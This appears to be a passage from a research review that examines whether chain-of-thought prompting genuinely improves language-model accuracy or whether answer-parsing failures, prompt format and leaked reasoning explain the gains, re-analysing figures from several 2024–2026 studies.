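In all the experiments so far, the examples help with a task that the model could also understand from the question. In other tasks, the examples are the only source of the rule. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine such datasets, with 8,594 items in all. The model sees several inputs with their outputs and has to produce the output for a new input. Some datasets transform coloured grids or lists of numbers, and others translate English into an invented language.

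Both conditions used the same examples, which contained no reasoning, but differed in whether the instructions asked the model to answer immediately or reason first. Direct answers scored 5.10 points higher on average, a relative difference of 20.42%, which implies averages of roughly 30% and 25%. On the two datasets where the number of examples could vary, the gap widened as the number rose from 3 to 15.

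Using the same examples in both conditions makes this a well-controlled comparison, but the examples fit direct answering better than reasoning. Each example goes straight from input to output, so a model that reasons first has to depart from the pattern. Wei and colleagues avoided this by giving each condition examples in its own format, but this put more information into the CoT prompt.

Two further experiments, on six of the models, help separate the effects of format and reasoning. In one, the model recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before it answered. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer, so distance between the examples and the answer lowers accuracy by itself. Yet on two datasets the models did better after reciting or counting than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer than the reasoning.

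In the other experiment, Zheng, Chen and colleagues moved the model's own reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the examples, and asked for a direct answer. The answer then came right after the examples, in the same form. Accuracy rose well above the ordinary CoT score but stayed below the score for plain direct answers. The rise suggests that much of the loss under CoT came from placing the reasoning between the examples and the answer. The remaining gap can't come from a long reply or a break in the pattern, and most likely reflects errors in the reasoning.

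The models were poor at stating the rule. On MiniSCAN, one of the invented-language tasks, they both inferred and applied the rule in only 5.32% of cases, but they answered 16.65% of the items correctly with chain of thought. Many right answers must therefore have followed a wrong explanation. Zheng, Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model also picks up the pattern without putting it into words, much as it does when answering directly. If so, the written reasoning on these tasks is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, even for an overseer who reads all of it.

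## A large comparison in which the parsing was checked

In many of the experiments so far, nobody reported how often the extractor failed on the direct answers. Sprague and colleagues ran direct and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts on 14 models and 20 datasets, and published the share of unreadable answers for nearly every combination. Their results therefore show how much of the CoT gain remains when parsing failures are rare.

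They also searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for earlier results and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. The table instead shows the average accuracy in their own runs, without examples in the prompt. "Soft reasoning" covers tasks, such as murder mysteries and law-school reading passages, that need more than simple inferences but have no agreed formal method.

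| Type of task | Direct | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Symbolic (mostly logic) | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |

Some individual gains are much larger. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K (66.9 points), and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 22.8% to 64.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems (41.6 points). Sprague and colleagues report these as the largest gains on the two tests, but their full results include slightly larger ones: 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o mini on MATH.

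### What the safeguards measured

Sprague and colleagues adapted their extractors to particular models and datasets, and changed prompts that produced too many unreadable answers. The share of unreadable answers was usually below 5%. The highest shares were 15.2% for direct answers and 15.0% for CoT, both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To check that models answered directly when told to, the researchers recorded the average character position where the answer began. On GSM8K, this ranged across models from 22 to 37 for direct replies and from 437 to 1,048 for CoT replies. Eight of the 14 models averaged exactly 28 for direct replies. A short equation would fit in that space, but the identical averages suggest that a set phrase came before the number. On the law-school questions, most models' direct answers began at position 24 or 25 on average. The printed CoT prompt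 for these questions asks for the phrase "The answer is therefore", which takes up 24 characters with the following space.

Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers on GSM8K began at position 30 on average, and its CoT answers at position 834. At most a few of the direct replies could have contained written-out solutions. If most direct answers began at position 28, only about 1 in 400 could have begun as late as a typical CoT answer.

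They also repeated the comparison on ten of the models with examples in the prompt. Like Wei and colleagues, they used examples with only the answers for direct answering and examples with worked solutions for CoT.

### Why parsing cannot explain the arithmetic gain

Unreadable answers made up 2.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's direct replies on GSM8K. If all of them were correct, its direct score would rise from 18.5% to at most 21.0%, and the gain would still be at least 64.4 points. The same calculation leaves a gain of at least 22 points for each of the 14 models.

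The extractor could also have misread answers, and the share of unreadable replies doesn't include those errors. But to account for the whole gain, it would have had to misread about two-thirds of the direct replies, and nearly all of the direct replies were short phrases ending in a number.

If the models had been unsure of the answer format, examples should have raised their direct scores. For the ten models tested with and without examples, adding eight answer-only examples changed the direct score on GSM8K by between −0.4 and +2.3 points. Examples made a larger difference to Llama 3.1 70B's CoT score, which rose from 85.6% to 96.1% as the share of unreadable answers fell from 10.5% to 0.1%. The format had therefore reduced this model's measured gain from CoT, which was 48.6 points without examples and 57.0 with them.

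Another experiment separates understanding a problem from calculating its answer. Sprague and colleagues had models write a Python program for each GSM8K problem, then obtained the result in three ways. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores, all with examples in the prompt.

| How the answer was obtained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no program | 20.1% |
| Program, then direct answer | 19.6% |
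| Program, then step-by-step working | 78.7% |
| Program, run by a Python interpreter | 80.3% |

The model wrote a correct program for most of the problems, but it could rarely give the program's result without working through it. At most 1.3% of the outputs were unusable in any of these conditions, so the low direct scores reflect a failure to calculate.

The same model's MMLU results allow a comparison between subjects that use the same answer format. On the "miscellaneous" questions, the model scored 83.9% when answering directly and 89.9% with CoT. On elementary mathematics, it scored 46.8% directly and 88.4% with CoT. If the model had a general difficulty answering with letters, its direct score would have been lower on both subjects.

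### Equations on MMLU

Sprague and colleagues divided the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign, a simple sign of calculation. About 10% of the questions fell into the equals-sign group. They report that as much as 95% of the CoT gain came from this group. The figure closest to 95% in their full results is 94.0%, for Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points. Across the 14 models, the group's share of the gain ranged from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%.

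The pattern is clearer on MMLU-Pro, where the gains are larger and questions with an equals sign accounted for about 80% or more of the gain for every model except Mistral 7B. Parsing failures spread evenly over the test would not concentrate the gain in those questions. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, however, 5.4 of the 6.0 points gained came from questions without an equals sign, and these results don't show whether better reasoning or an easier format produced them.

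### Smaller gains that parsing can explain

If 10% of answers are unreadable, that matters little when the gain is 60 points, but it can create an apparent gain on a task where reasoning makes little difference. The last column below shows the gain after dividing each score by its share of readable answers. This correction assumes that unreadable answers were marked wrong, which is consistent with Llama 3.1 70B's CoT scores on GSM8K.

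| Model and test | Unreadable, direct | Unreadable, CoT | CoT gain | Gain among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 10.7% | 0.7% | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, StrategyQA | 11.7% | 0.3% | 7.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o, FOLIO (logic) | 12.3% | 0.0% | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B, MMLU-Pro | 12.2% | 2.0% | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 1.1% | 8.6% | −6.4 | −0.8 |
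| Claude 3 Haiku, GSM8K | 12.7% | 0.3% | 66.5 | 63.4 |

Format artifacts could account for the whole gain for Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and about half of it for GPT-4o. The correction also nearly eliminates the loss on CommonsenseQA. The last column would be wrong if the unreadable answers belonged to unusually hard questions, but the runs with examples support it in two cases. With examples, Qwen 2 72B's direct score on MMLU-Pro rose from 44.3% to 51.6%, slightly above the 50.5% that the correction implies, and the gain shrank to 10.9 points. Gemma's direct score on StrategyQA rose from 66.4% to 73.3%.

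These are among the worst cases in the study, so they don't invalidate its averages. But a gain of 5 or 10 points for one model on one dataset needs its own check, even in a study where few answers were unreadable overall.

### Readable answers that are still suspicious

The extractor found an answer in all of Llama 2 7B's direct replies to the simpler deductive problems in ContextHub, a logic test with three possible answers. Only 8.3% were correct, far below the 33% expected from guessing. The model may have mostly given a label that was rarely correct, or the extractor may have extracted the wrong answers. Checking for below-chance scores therefore catches faults that counting unreadable answers misses. CoT raised the score by 39.4 points, to 47.7%, but with three examples in the prompt it added only 18.7 points.

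The GPQA results look wrong for a different reason. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% in both conditions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though all their replies could be parsed. An answer key that no longer matched the order of the options would produce this pattern and hide any gain. Sprague and colleagues count GPQA among their four mathematical datasets. Without it, the average mathematical gain would be about 37 points instead of 27.6.

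The direct scores may also depend on the prompt. Sprague and colleagues tried four CoT prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and found little difference between them, but they report no similar test of direct prompts. A different layout or a second copy of the question might have raised the direct scores without any written reasoning. The way a tokenizer splits numbers could also make one-step arithmetic harder for some models, and their checks would not detect this.

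These possibilities matter more for small gains than for the large gains on arithmetic. In Greenblatt's experiments, repeating an arithmetic problem raised the direct scores of some newer models by up to 17 points but did not improve the score of GPT-4o, which Sprague and colleagues tested. Even if direct scores on GSM8K rose by 17 points, most models would still gain a lot from reasoning.

### Published gains and the new measurements

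For mathematics, the average gain from CoT was 12.3 points in the published papers and 27.6 in the new runs, where parsing was checked. One might expect the opposite if format faults had greatly inflated the earlier results. The average published gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks and 6.9 for logic. Outside these three categories, average accuracy in the papers was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

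This comparison cannot show whether earlier gains were inflated, because the models, datasets and task categories all differ. Many of the papers tested older models, which may have gained little from CoT because they reasoned poorly. When a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues took the best result for each condition, which would remove some faulty direct baselines. An average gain near zero could also occur if faults in both conditions cancelled out.

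A proper test would use the same models and questions as the earlier papers, and either apply a checked extractor to the original replies or run the models again with a better direct prompt. ScienceQA would be a good place to start because it is one of the few benchmarks outside mathematics and logic with a large published gain from reasoning. Sprague and colleagues find that gain hard to interpret without results for each subject, and they did not run ScienceQA themselves. Li and colleagues showed that scoring the answer letter immediately after a reasoning cue can produce a false gain of about 30 points on this benchmark.

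### A default prompt is not a direct prompt

A report from the Wharton School covers somewhat newer models. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a selection from GPQA. They asked each question 25 times under each of three conditions:

- Direct: the prompt asked for just the answer, without explanation or thinking.
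- Step by step: the prompt added "Think step by step."
- Default: the prompt gave no instruction about reasoning and also dropped the required wording for the answer.

The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini gained 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude's gain is further reason to doubt the earlier GPQA results, because a model that scores at chance in both conditions can't gain 11.7 points.

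In the default condition, most replies included brief reasoning before the answer. Subtracting the default score from the step-by-step score therefore compares a little reasoning with more reasoning. The difference may be close to zero even on a task that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. The default prompt also changes the answer format, so a difference between default and direct scores could come from the reasoning, the extractor or both.

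The direct condition has a similar problem for the three reasoning models, which think before replying whatever the prompt asks. The step-by-step prompt changed their average scores by +2.9 points (o3-mini), +3.1 (o4-mini) and −3.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). These changes measure the instruction's effect on a model that already reasons, not the gain from CoT over a no-reasoning baseline.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials. By this measure, CoT lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2 points. They conclude that reasoning can introduce errors on questions that a model would otherwise get right. Occasional unreadable replies could also lower this score. If 2% of replies were unreadable at random, a model whose readable replies were all correct would still get all 25 trials right on only 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, of the questions. On GPQA, Sprague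 and colleagues found 15.0% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's CoT replies unreadable, compared with 0.7% of its direct ones. Meincke and colleagues used different prompts, so their rate may have been much lower, but their summary of the results doesn't report it.

### Thinking switched off in newer models

Many recent models can be compared with their thinking mode on and off, but switching it off often only moves the reasoning into the visible reply. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They had another model judge whether the text before each answer contained a reasoning step, and its judgments agreed with human labels 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote a reasoning step in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions.

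A strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from nearly zero to about 40% across the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely. Average accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 points, while accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable. The fall suggests that visible working had been raising the "thinking off" score on open-ended questions, though a strict prompt could also cause format errors. Most replies still contained other text, so even the lower score may be too high for a no-reasoning baseline.

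Other studies found similar leaks. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the "no think" command in hybrid models, which can run with or without thinking, as a softened form of thinking. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared 25 pairs of thinking and non-thinking runs of models that accept images, and found that the most common fault was reasoning in the visible answer.

In Bayram's pilot, thinking raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points for seven of the ten models and lowered it for the other three. However, three small models hit the token limit before answering in 48 to 80 of their 100 thinking replies.

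### A repeat with short direct replies

If a model has no hidden thinking, a tight limit on reply length prevents long visible reasoning more reliably than an instruction does. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) used such limits to test three models without hidden thinking, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. It capped direct replies at 32 tokens on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge and at 64 on MATH, and chain-of-thought replies at 2,048. Each test had 800 questions.

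CoT added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH for all three models, but only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On these four tests, the extractor failed on 44 of 9,600 direct replies and 86 of 9,600 CoT replies. Even if all 44 direct failures had come from one model on one test, they would have affected only 5.5% of that model's direct answers on that test.

Calculations cut off by the short limit probably explain little of the gain, because Llama 3.1 8B's direct score on GSM8K was 13.8%, not far below the 18.5% that Sprague and colleagues measured. Kurtulush also found that direct accuracy fell as problems needed more consecutive steps, while CoT accuracy stayed about the same. We would expect this if the model runs out of computation in its few forward passes.

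Kurtulush cites an older result from Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters to output only the final answer, and it scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the intermediate steps. A poorly worded prompt is unlikely to explain the low direct score, because training should have made the answer format familiar.

Kurtulush had registered a prediction that CoT would not help, or would even do harm, on tests such as MMLU and ARC. After two scoring errors in an earlier version of the paper were corrected, CoT did no harm on either test. The one remaining loss was on HumanEval, a programming test, where the smaller Qwen model fell from 74.4% to 45.7% with CoT. HumanEval is also the only test that the reported extraction failures don't cover. Its extractor runs only the longest code block in a reply, so it could miss a correct function in a shorter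 block. But the other two models gained 9 and 23 points under the same rule, so to explain the loss, this problem would have to affect the smaller Qwen model much more than the others.
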